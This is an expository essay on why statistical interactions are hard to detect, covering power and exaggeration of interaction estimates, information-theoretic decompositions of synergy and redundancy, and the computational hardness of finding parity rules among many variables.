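The first factor comes from the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. Suppose a trial has *N* people, half of them women, and half of each sex get a treatment. If individual outcomes have standard deviation σ, the average for *m* people has variance σ²/*m*. The main effect is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 people each, so its variance is 4σ²/*N* and its standard error is 2σ/√*N*. The interaction is the effect among women minus the effect among men, which involves four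 averages of *N*/4 people each. Its variance is 16σ²/*N* and its standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of *N*, estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many people.

The second factor comes from assuming that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, if the treatment raises a score by 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. Because the effect is half as large, the number of people needed quadruples again.

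Suppose a trial has 80% power for the main effect, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant one. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total, for its estimate to pass the threshold 80% of the time. The interaction is half as large and has twice the standard error, so it is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and its estimate passes the threshold about 10% of the time.

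The statistically significant estimates are badly exaggerated. To count as significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is already 2.8 times the true value of 0.7. In Gelman's simulation, the average significant estimate is 2.4, more than three times the true value. He concludes that researchers who fail to find the main effect they expected, and then search the interactions for something significant, will mostly find noise. He recommends accepting that estimates of interactions will be very uncertain, rather than assuming that the interactions are zero.

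Low power for interactions seems to be normal. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports a review of 159 recent studies from influential psychology journals, in which the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. Statistically significant estimates at that power are about 2.4 times too large on average, by the calculation above.

Leaving interactions out of the analysis also causes problems. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2019), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 field experiments from leading economics journals that tested several treatments in combination. In 19 of them, the main analysis left out some or all of the interactions. The economists reanalysed the 15 whose data they could get, with the interactions included, and 29 of 55 significant results stopped being significant.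 Larger standard errors in the fuller analysis explain part of that loss, but about a quarter of all the estimates also changed sign. They also criticise the common practice of testing for an interaction and dropping it if the test is not significant, because these tests have such low power that researchers will drop most real interactions as well.

Gelman's argument extends to higher orders. A triple interaction is the difference between two pair interactions, one for each setting of the third variable. Its standard error is therefore twice as large again. If its size is also half that of the pair interaction, it takes another 16 times as much data. In general, an interaction of order *d* takes 16^(*d*−1) times as many observations as a main effect:

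| Order | Standard error | Assumed size | Observations needed | Power in the original trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ/√*N* | 20 | *N* | 80% |
| 2 | 4σ/√*N* | 10 | 16*N* | 10% |
| 3 | 8σ/√*N* | 5 | 256*N* | 5% |
| 4 | 16σ/√*N* | 2.5 | 4,096*N* | 5% |

A test with this threshold comes out significant 5% of the time even when there is no effect, so the original trial is practically useless for orders 3 and 4. A significant estimate of the triple interaction would be about 13 times too large on average, and nearly a third of such estimates would have the wrong sign.

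### When the factor is not 16

Gelman (2023), in a second post under nearly the same title, gives exceptions to his own rule. If the main effect is *M* and the interaction is *I*, the interaction takes (2*M*/*I*)² times as much data:

| Effect in group 1 | Effect in group 2 | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
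| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| 30 | −10 | 10 | 40 | a quarter |

When an effect is present in only one group, finding the interaction thus needs no extra data. The last row, which is not Gelman's, shows a crossover, and there the interaction is easier to find than the main effect. If the effects were 20 and −20, as in a parity rule, the main effect would be zero, so no amount of data would reveal one.

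The factor also depends on what "main effect" means. Gelman averages the effect over both groups, but economists and medical researchers often use the effect in a baseline group, such as people who receive none of the other treatments in the trial. Only half of the participants then contribute to the estimate of the main effect, so its standard error is √2 times larger, while the interaction is no easier to estimate than before. For an interaction half the size of this baseline effect, Muralidharan and colleagues get a factor of 8 instead of 16, and an average exaggeration of 2.5 times instead of 3.5.

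Gelman simulated 1,000 observations with σ = 10. When he coded the two values of each variable as −½ and +½, the standard errors were 0.63 for a main effect and 1.26 for an interaction. When he coded them as −1 and +1, as in the Fourier expansion, all the standard errors were 0.31. The second coding doesn't make the interaction easier to detect, because the coefficients change too. The main effect of 20 becomes a coefficient of 10, and the interaction of 10 becomes 2.5, so the ratio of coefficient to standard error is still four times smaller for the interaction than for the main effect.

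In this second coding, with balanced data, the number of observations needed to detect a term is inversely proportional to the square of its coefficient, whatever the term's order. Under Gelman's assumption, each further order cuts the squared coefficient to a sixteenth. The three-way interaction in the majority rule is as large as each main effect, so it takes no more data to detect. In the all-up rule on *d* switches, every coefficient except the constant is 2^(1−*d*), so each added switch quadruples the data needed to detect any main effect or interaction.

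*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, takes up this objection. It simulates experiments on 40 people in which two main effects and their interaction have equal coefficients, and finds a power of about 35% for all three. The mathematics supports this result, though the tutorial notes that real interactions may often be smaller. The figure of 16 rests on a guess about how fast effects shrink from one order to the next. That guess seems reasonable for a treatment that works on most people but would be poor for a combination lock, so the size of interactions in real systems has to be measured.

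The tutorial also describes two situations in which interactions are harder to detect even if the underlying coefficients are equal. Both are common when researchers observe variables instead of setting them.

Interactions are harder to detect when the variables cover a narrow range. If each variable varies only half as much as it could, the variation due to each main effect falls by half, but the variation due to the product of two variables falls to a quarter. Detecting a main effect then takes 4 times as much data as before, a two-variable interaction 16 times and a three-variable interaction 64 times.

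Measurement error also makes interactions harder to detect, because multiplying variables compounds their errors. If someone misreads each switch 10% of the time, the correlation between the recorded and true positions is 0.8 for one switch and 0.8^*d* for a product of *d* switches. Misreading therefore raises the data needed by a factor of 1.6 for a main effect, 3.8 for a three-way interaction and 87 for a ten-way interaction.

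When two variables are correlated, their interaction can be easier to detect than either main effect. This happened in the tutorial's simulation because the main effects were hard to tell apart, while the product of the two variables was nearly uncorrelated with either one.

### Testing many combinations

A learner who does not know which variables interact has to test many combinations, and some will look significant by chance. With 1,000 variables and the usual 5% threshold, about 25,000 of the 499,500 pairs would look significant even if no variables interacted.

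As with single variables, the remedy is to raise the threshold about as fast as √(2 ln *H*) for *H* tests, because the chance that noise alone exceeds *t* standard errors falls roughly as e^(−*t*²/2). The number of observations needed grows with the square of the threshold, and so with ln *H*. For combinations of *d* variables out of *n*, ln *H* is at most *d* ln *n*.

Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size*, calculated how the number of tests affects power and sample size in genetics, where a study may test a million genetic variants. They allowed at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm. If a study has 80% power for a single test, its power drops to 10% with a thousand tests and to 0.4% with a million. But restoring 80% power takes only 5 times as many participants for a million tests, 7 times for a billion and 9 times for a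 trillion. Each tenfold increase in tests requires a smaller percentage increase in participants. Going from one test to ten takes 70% more, while going from one million to ten million takes 13% more.

Their formula can be combined with Gelman's assumption. For a thousand switches, the number of observations relative to a test of one known main effect is roughly:

| Order | Terms to test | Factor for smaller effects | Factor for many tests | Both together |
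|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 16 | 4.8 | 77 |
| 3 | 166 million | 256 | 6.5 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 4,096 | 8.0 | 33,000 |

If 100 observations are enough for the single test, a search through all triples needs about 170,000. Almost all of the increase comes from the assumption that effects shrink as more variables interact. If the triple term were as large as a main effect, as it is in the majority function, 650 observations would be enough.

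Learning a whole rule is harder than detecting one of its terms, but the data needed can still grow slowly with the number of variables. For a long time, the best general method for rules of order at most *d* needed a number of observations proportional to *n*^*d* log *n*. It estimated the coefficient of every product of up to *d* switches, and the small errors in those estimates added up. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, reduced the number of observations to a multiple of log *n*. Their method also estimates every coefficient from the same observations, but keeps only those above a threshold. This works because of an inequality from the 1930s, which implies that if the outcome always lies between −1 and 1, a rule of order *d* has a limited number of large coefficients, however many variables there are, and the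 small ones contribute little in total.

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili also show that the number of observations must grow at least logarithmically with *n* for the learner to be almost certain of success, even for rules of order 1. With fewer than about log₂ *n* observations, two switches may well have been in the same position every time, so the learner can't tell which one the lamp copies.

The interaction order, *d*, matters far more. For a squared error of ε, the bound on the number of observations is proportional to 1/ε^(*d*+1), multiplied by a factor that grows faster than exponentially with *d*. With ε = 0.01, each further order raises the bound at least a hundredfold. This is an upper limit, and many rules will need far fewer observations. It also leaves out the time needed to compute billions of coefficients.

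## Information that variables carry only in combination

Whether a rule has interaction terms can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Mutual information avoids this problem, because relabelling or rescaling a variable leaves it unchanged as long as different values stay different. It measures how much, on average, finding out one variable reduces a learner's uncertainty about another. It also applies to groups of variables, so we can compare what a group reveals with what its members reveal separately.

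*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two extremes with letters. If one letter is in code and another holds the key, neither alone reveals anything about the message, but together they reveal all of it. If both letters contain the same unencrypted message, either one is enough.

### Measuring information in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. A lamp that is on with probability *p* has an entropy of

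*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 if the lamp is on half the time and 0 if its state is certain. The mutual information between switch A and lamp L is the entropy of the lamp minus the average entropy that remains once A is known:

*I*(A; L) = *H*(L) − *H*(L | A) = Σ *p*(*a*, *l*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *l*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*l*))]

The sum runs over all combinations of switch position *a* and lamp state *l*. It is zero only if A and L are independent, whereas a correlation can be zero even when the variables depend on each other.

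Suppose three boxes each have a lamp and two switches, and every switch is up half the time. In the first box, the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up (exclusive-or, or XOR). In the second, it is on only when both are up (AND). In the third, a rod joins the switches so that they always move together, and the lamp is on when they are up.

Under AND, the lamp is on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If A is down, the lamp is certainly off. If A is up, the lamp is on half the time and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.5 bits, and A provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The results for all three boxes are:

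| Box | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Together minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | +0.189 |
| Joined switches | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last column is the interaction information, a measure from the 1950s. A positive value means that the switches reveal more together than the sum of what they reveal separately, and a negative value means that they repeat each other. (Some researchers reverse the sign and call it co-information.)

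### How synergy and redundancy cancel

A zero in the last column can mean two different things. In a box with two lamps, called the separate box here, the left switch controls the left lamp and the right switch controls the right lamp. Each switch provides 1 bit about the pair of lamps, and together they provide 2 bits, so the interaction information is 0.

A mixed box replaces each switch with a panel of two switches. A rod joins the top switches of the two panels so that they move together, and the left lamp copies them. The bottom switches move independently, and the right lamp shows their XOR. Each panel alone again provides 1 bit, which is about the left lamp, and the two panels together provide 2 bits. The interaction information is again 0, but here it is 0 because the 1 bit that the panels repeat cancels the 1 bit that only their combination provides.

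Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that for two inputs the interaction information equals synergy minus redundancy. For three inputs it is even harder to interpret, because pure synergy and pure redundancy can give the same value. It is then the interaction information of A and B when C is known, minus the same quantity when C is unknown. Under three-way parity, which is purely synergistic, A and B act as an XOR once C is known, so the result is 1 − 0 = +1. If A, B and C are all copies of the lamp's state, and so purely redundant, A and B add nothing once C is known, and the result is 0 − (−1) = +1.

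### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Williams and Beer proposed splitting the information into parts, an approach now called partial information decomposition. For two inputs there are four parts:

- *I*(A; L) = redundant + unique to A
- *I*(B; L) = redundant + unique to B
- *I*(A, B; L) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

These are three equations with four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts. Williams and Beer defined redundancy. For each state of the lamp, they work out how much each input reduces the surprise of that state, take the smaller of the two figures, and average over states. Under AND, the lamp is on one time in four, which is a surprise of 2 bits. Knowing that A is up reduces this to 1 bit, so A provides 1 bit about "on". It provides only 0.082 bits about "off". The average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311, and B's figures are the same.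 The decompositions are:

| Box | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Joined switches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critics soon objected that this definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the separate box, although the two switches are independent and control different lamps. *Partial Information Decomposition*, from the manual of the software package dit, works through this case. Each switch halves the number of possible lamp states, and the definition counts these equal amounts of information as redundant even though they are about different lamps. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) raised an early version of the objection and offered a replacement definition for two inputs. The replacement satisfies the identity property, under which the redundancy in such a box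 equals the mutual information between the switches, here zero.

Not everyone accepts the identity property. Replacing the two lamps with one four-colour lamp does not change the mutual information. Each switch then rules out two of the four colours, and it is less obvious that the switches provide different kinds of information. Liardi and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to this example. They count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

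One popular alternative is BROJA, named after the initials of its five inventors. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that it keeps each input's relationship with the outcome fixed and rearranges everything else to make the joint information as small as possible. Any joint information the real system has above that minimum is synergy. BROJA gives sensible results for both two-lamp boxes, finding 2 bits of unique information in the separate box, and 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy in the mixed one. But it has awkward cases too. Suppose that half the time both switches are down and the lamp is off, and otherwise exactly one switch is up and the lamp is on. BROJA finds no unique information in either switch, even though, according to dit, a switch that is up seems to reveal something that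 the other does not.

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that definitions that allow no negative parts can differ in only one number. Raising redundancy raises synergy and lowers each unique part by the same amount. For AND, redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits and synergy anywhere from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. For XOR and joined switches, redundancy can take only one value, so all these definitions agree, and the dispute concerns mixed cases rather than pure synergy.

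### More than two inputs

The number of parts grows from 4 for two inputs to 18 for three and 166 for four. Williams and Beer give more than 5 × 10²² parts for eight inputs, but the mutual informations provide only 255 equations to determine them.

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that BROJA does not extend to more than two inputs without producing negative parts. The standard counterexample has three switches, where A and B are free and C is always their XOR, and the outcome is the setting of all three. Any two switches determine the third, so the total is 2 bits. A learner can find the position of A from A alone or from B and C together, so that information forms one part of 1 bit. The same holds for B and for C. These three parts add up to 3 bits, which exceeds the total, so another part must be negative.

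Recent work has made such conflicts harder to avoid. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that the conflict with the identity property arises for every number of inputs from three up, even if the property applies only to independent inputs. They also found a conflict that does not involve this property at all. No decomposition can keep three basic features of mutual information: it is never negative, relabelling does not change it, and it obeys a chain rule. (The chain rule states that the information about two outcomes equals the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known.)

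Lyu, Clark and Raviv's *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) defines synergy and unique information for many inputs without Williams and Beer's scheme for dividing information into parts. In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), they argue that the scheme itself is flawed. They construct two systems whose parts are all identical but whose total information differs, so no rule could recover the total from the parts.

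Their proof assumes that each part contains exactly the information its label describes. The parts in Williams and Beer's decomposition always add up to the right total, for any number of inputs, but their method gives answers like the one for the separate box. The results seem to rule out a decomposition with every attractive property, though a less perfect one may be good enough for a given purpose.

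A learner looking for a pattern doesn't need a decomposition, because the mutual information between the outcome and each group of variables is well defined. It measures how much the learner can find out about the outcome by inspecting that group.

### Why parity is invisible to partial inspection

Here is the average information, in bits, that a learner gets from one, two or all three switches under the three-switch rules used earlier:

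| Switches known | Majority | All up | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.294 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.544 | 1 |

In the earlier 20-switch parity example, knowing all but one of the relevant switches doesn't help predict the lamp. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) state more generally in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that a parity of *k* bits is uncorrelated with any function of *k* − 1 or fewer bits. A learner that improves its guess step by step therefore can't tell whether it is getting closer, because all wrong guesses look equally bad.

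Many practical methods add one variable at a time. A decision-tree learner picks the switch that best separates observations with the lamp on from those with it off, divides the observations by that switch's position, and repeats the process within each group. The ID3 method scores each switch by its mutual information with the lamp. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when the lamp follows the XOR of two unknown switches. Every switch scores zero, relevant or not, so the learner may split on a number of switches proportional to *n* before it predicts better than chance.

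When the output of a box with a thousand switches is the parity of two of them, a learner choosing at random has a 1 in 500 chance of picking a relevant switch first. Once it has that switch, the other relevant one provides a full bit of information about the output. Under three-way parity, the learner must find two relevant switches before the third provides any information, and the chance that its first two choices are both relevant is about 1 in 170,000.

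Starting with all the switches and discarding one at a time is rarely practical for a learner who can only observe a large box. Each relevant switch carries a full bit of information about the lamp once all the others are known, but measuring this requires pairs of observations that differ in only one switch, and such pairs almost never occur by chance. A learner who can operate the switches can create them. If the lamp never misfires, moving each switch once and watching the lamp identifies every relevant switch in *n* moves.

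### When the switches are uneven

So far we have assumed that each switch is up exactly half the time, which is rare outside designed experiments. Suppose the switches are still independent, but each has an average position of *δ* on the scale from −1 to +1. A switch with *δ* = 0.2 is up 60% of the time.

Write each relevant switch as *x* = *δ* + *z*, where *z* is its deviation from the average. A parity of three switches then becomes

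*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ = *δ*³ + *δ*²(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃) + *δ*(*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₃ + *z*₂*z*₃) + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃

The rule now has main effects, with coefficient *δ*². *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes this as turning a single product into a staircase, with terms of every order that a learner can pick up from lowest to highest. For *k* relevant switches, each main effect has coefficient *δ*^(*k*−1), which for small *δ* is also roughly the correlation between each relevant switch and the lamp. Irrelevant switches still have zero correlation with the lamp.

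The table gives the approximate number of observations needed for an 80% chance of detecting one relevant switch, using the usual 5% threshold and a single test:

| Relevant switches | Up 50% of the time | Up 60% | Up 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | never | 5,000 | 40 |
| 5 | never | 3 million | 120 |
| 10 | never | 30 trillion | 1,200 |

According to *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008), every rule on *k* independent switches is correlated with each of its relevant switches, unless the switches' averages happen to fall in a set that a random choice would almost never hit. But the correlation can still be far too faint to detect, as in the 60% column.

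Very uneven switches help most. Cornacchia and Mossel point out that if each switch is up with probability 1 − 1/*k*, the computing time needed to find the relevant ones grows only polynomially with *k*. But the observations then include hardly any settings with about half the switches up. In their experiments, ordinary neural networks trained on such data fit it perfectly but still made many errors on evenly set switches. They propose training first on uneven settings, which reveal the relevant switches, and then on even ones, though this requires someone who can supply both kinds.

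Unevenness can also help learners that add one variable at a time, when few switches are relevant. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach, 2019) proves that if each switch's probability of being up is shifted by a small random amount, ID3 learns any rule on about log *n* switches in a reasonable time.

Blanc and colleagues showed that this does not extend to every rule with a small decision tree. In their counterexample, a few "address" bits determine which of many "memory" switches the lamp copies. Each address bit is the parity of several switches, so those switches correlate very faintly with the lamp. The memory switches correlate more strongly, so the learner examines them first, even though they are of little use without the address. As a result, it builds an enormous tree when a small one would be enough.

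### False synergy from small samples

So far, the probabilities were known, but a learner usually has to estimate them. The obvious method is to put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information, which gives an estimate that is too high on average. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that this happens because, in a finite sample, chance produces differences between the groups being compared, and the formula counts these differences as information.

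The size of the error follows from a classical result, which *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) reports. The naive estimate of the entropy of a variable with *r* possible values is too low by about (*r* − 1)/(2*N*) for *N* observations. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the switches, plus the entropy of the lamp, minus the entropy of both together. For *k* switches these have 2^*k*, 2 and 2^(*k*+1) possible values, so the errors combine to

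[(2^(*k*+1) − 1) − (2^*k* − 1) − 1] / (2*N* ln 2) = (2^*k* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2)

If a lamp follows a coin toss, switches carry no information about it, but with 1,000 observations, three switches appear to provide 7/1,386 = 0.005 bits. Seven switches appear to provide 127/1,386 = 0.092 bits, about as much as one switch that really matches the lamp 68% of the time. The seven single-switch estimates add up to only 0.005 bits, so nearly all of the 0.092 looks like synergy. Each further switch roughly doubles the error. The formula gives 0.74 bits for ten switches, but *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) restricts it to samples at least as large as the number of possible values, and ten switches have 1,024 combinations. A direct calculation gives about 0.63 bits out of a possible 1.

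Adding a variable to a group never lowers the naive estimate of the group's information, so a learner who simply looks for the most informative group will always favor larger ones.

Lorenz and colleagues studied how this error affects the parts of a decomposition. If each of two inputs has *R* possible values and the outcome has *S*, the error in synergy grows as *S*·*R*²/*N*, while the error in redundancy grows at most as *S*·*R*/*N*. With three inputs, the error in three-way synergy grows as *S*·*R*³/*N*. They tested this on recordings of neuron pairs from mouse auditory cortex, mouse hippocampus and the auditory cortex of a monkey. The errors in the naive estimates of synergy were about 60%, 200% and 800% of the corrected values. In both sets of auditory recordings, the naive estimates wrongly put synergy above redundancy.

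Their most direct evidence comes from magnetic recordings of brain activity in 30 people looking at pictures. Brain activity before a picture appears cannot contain information about it, yet the naive estimates showed a good deal of joint information and synergy among three visual areas. Correcting the estimates removed both. After the picture appeared, the corrected three-way synergy was not significantly different from zero.

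One correction is to shuffle the outcomes at random, so that no real dependence remains, and subtract the information that still appears. Another is to repeat the estimate with half and a quarter of the data and extrapolate to an infinite sample. For two inputs, Lorenz and colleagues find that these methods work well if the number of observations, *N*, is above 4·*S*·*R*², which is only 32 for two switches and a lamp. Some synergy between neurons remained in all three sets of recordings even after the most conservative correction, so not all reported synergy is false.

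False synergy is mainly a problem for detecting weak effects. If a lamp's state is the parity of seven switches, the switches together provide a full bit of information about it, while 1,000 observations of an unrelated lamp typically give 0.092 bits, plus or minus about 0.012. The parity pattern is therefore hard to miss when the right seven switches are examined together.

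## The cost of searching for the right combination of variables

A rule that depends on the parity of seven switches is easy to see once someone examines the right seven together, but a box of 100 switches contains about 16 billion sets of seven. A learner can therefore have enough observations to identify the rule and still not find it.

### Learning without new facts

In *Fact-Free Learning*, Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) studied this problem for ordinary people trying to understand the world. In their example, Ann thinks Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name a war between two democracies. She suggests England and the United States in 1812, Bob sets colonial wars aside, and Ann, who can't think of another, becomes less worried. Bob has given her no new facts. She already knew about the wars but had sorted them by date and place, not by type of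 government.

Suppose a person's knowledge is a table with a row for each case and a column for each of *m* variables. The person looks for a few variables that together predict an outcome, such as a country's economic growth. The task is to find out whether any set of *k* variables reaches a given R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a weighted sum of those variables accounts for. Trying every set of 13 variables out of 100 requires about 7 × 10¹⁵ regressions, which would take more than 22 years at ten million per second. A computer a thousand times faster would take about eight days for sets of 13, but about two million years for sets of 26.

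Aragones and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete for every R² above zero. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the check is a single regression. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a quick method for solving one of them would give a quick method for all the others. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which has been open since 1971 according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Most researchers believe that none exists. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing "warmup" for the full question.

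The proof for regression translates another NP-complete problem, exact cover, into a choice of variables. Exact cover asks whether someone can pick groups from a list so that every item belongs to exactly one of the groups picked. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3, and the groups are P = {1, 2}, Q = {3} and R = {2, 3}. Each group gets two variables, X and Z:

| Row | X_P | X_Q | X_R | Z_P | Z_Q | Z_R | Outcome |
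|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Group P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Group Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Can three variables predict the outcome perfectly? To get the group rows right, the regression must use X or Z for every group. Since it may use only three variables, it uses exactly one per group, with a coefficient of 1. The item rows then come out right only if each item belongs to exactly one group whose X was chosen. In this case X_P + X_Q + Z_R works, because P and Q together cover every item once. So a quick way to choose regressors would also solve exact cover quickly. (The full construction adds a mirror image of every row, which makes all the averages zero, and two rows that no variable can explain, which lower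 the best R² from 1 to any chosen value.)

Aragones and colleagues conclude that two people with the same facts can notice different regularities, and so keep disagreeing even after they have shared everything they know. They can also disagree because one of them accepts a less accurate rule for the sake of simplicity. Someone who improves a rule by swapping one or two variables at a time can get stuck with a mediocre one, and which rule they end up with depends on the one they started with. All of this can happen without anyone being lazy or irrational. In the standard Bayesian model, by contrast, a perfectly rational person never changes their mind without new information.

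The theorem applies only when *k* can grow along with *m*. For a fixed *k*, trying every set takes at most about *m*^*k* regressions, which counts as quick in theory, even if *m*¹³ is hopeless in practice. The theorem also concerns only the worst case. Aragones and colleagues reply that NP-complete problems tend to be hard on average too, but this seems too strong for regression. If the variables are uncorrelated with one another, the R² of a set is the sum of its members' squared correlations with the outcome. The best 13 variables are then the 13 with the largest squared correlations, and finding them takes 100 one-variable regressions. Finally, the theorem doesn't rule out a quick method that nearly always finds a rule almost as good as the best one, and Aragones and colleagues leave open whether such a method exists.

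### Few bits, many combinations

Parity is stronger evidence because it is hard to find even when the switches are independent of one another. Suppose a lamp follows the parity of 5 out of 100 switches without error. There are 75 million sets of five, so specifying the right one takes 26.2 bits. Each observation eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 27 observations, an average of about half a wrong set remains, and after 40, the chance that any wrong set remains is about 1 in 15,000.

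The data needed grow slowly with the size of the problem, but the time needed to try every set does not:

| Switches | Relevant | Bits needed | Possible sets | Time at a billion sets per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 27 | 75 million | 0.08 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 | 43 | 8.3 trillion | 2.3 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 44 | 17 trillion | 4.8 hours |
| 100 | 20 | 69 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 17,000 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 78 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 million years |

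Whether a learner can avoid trying every set depends on how it uses its observations. In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Kearns described a broad class of learners that use only averages, which they get through statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some quantity, such as how often the lamp agrees with switch A, accurate to within a tolerance τ. Correlations, ordinary regression and the usual scores in decision trees all fit this description, and the training of neural networks roughly does too.

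Parity is hard for these learners because each query can test only a small fraction of the possible sets. A query about a parity lamp amounts to comparing the lamp with some function of the switches, and the true answer is the coefficient of the lamp's product in that function's Fourier expansion. The squares of all the coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² products can have a coefficient larger than τ. For every other product, "zero" is an acceptable answer, and it rules out only those 1/τ² products. With τ = 0.1, each query tests at most 100 of the 75 million sets, so the learner may need 750,000 queries. A smaller τ tests more sets at once, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² observations. The number of queries times the number of observations per query must therefore be at least about the number of sets, which grows as *n*^*k*. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*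 (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with the roughly *k* log *n* observations that are enough in principle.

Gaussian elimination is an exception because it works with individual observations, and it solves the noiseless problem quickly. It adds equations together so that switches cancel. With 100 switches, each final equation combines about 50 observations. If the lamp misfires 10% of the time, a sum of *m* observations is correct with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8^*m*. For 50 observations this is 50.0007%, which is barely better than guessing, so the method is useless. The data still contain the answer, because misfires at this rate destroy only about half the information in each observation. In principle, identifying five switches out of 100 takes about 50 observations instead of 27.

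According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), every known algorithm for finding the *k* relevant switches among *n* in a noisy parity takes time *n* to a power that grows in proportion to *k*, even with unlimited observations. Researchers usually conjecture that no algorithm can do better. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) traces the use of noisy parity as a hardness assumption in cryptography and learning theory to the early 1990s, so the conjecture has survived for more than thirty years in a field where people try to break such assumptions. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses a version of the conjecture to show that another kind of hidden structure is out of reach for learners that receive only samples.

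Some versions of the problem are easier than others. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* notes that a rule involving a few variables is more tractable than one involving an arbitrary number. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) finds special arrangements of noisy equations that are easy to solve.

A related belief turned out to be wrong in November 2026. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems that cryptographers had thought hard even for quantum computers. Three independent researchers confirmed the result to NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Like noisy parity, these problems involve noisy linear equations, but they have extra algebraic structure and a modulus much larger than 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the versions without that structure are "apparently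 still standing". The algorithm doesn't solve noisy parity, but it is a reason to be a little less confident in the conjecture.

### Rules that a learner can climb

Many rules with high-order interactions are much easier to find than parity because they also have lower-order terms. For example, two graded lamps might each be controlled by three of 100 switches. Relative to a baseline, the brightness of one is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, and that of the other is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Both rules have *n* = 100, *k* = 3 and *d* = 3.

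For the sum, a learner can proceed like this:

1. Compare the lamp with each of the 100 switches. Only *x*₁ is correlated with it.
2. Compare the lamp with the product of *x*₁ and each of the other 99 switches. Only *x*₁*x*₂ is correlated with it.
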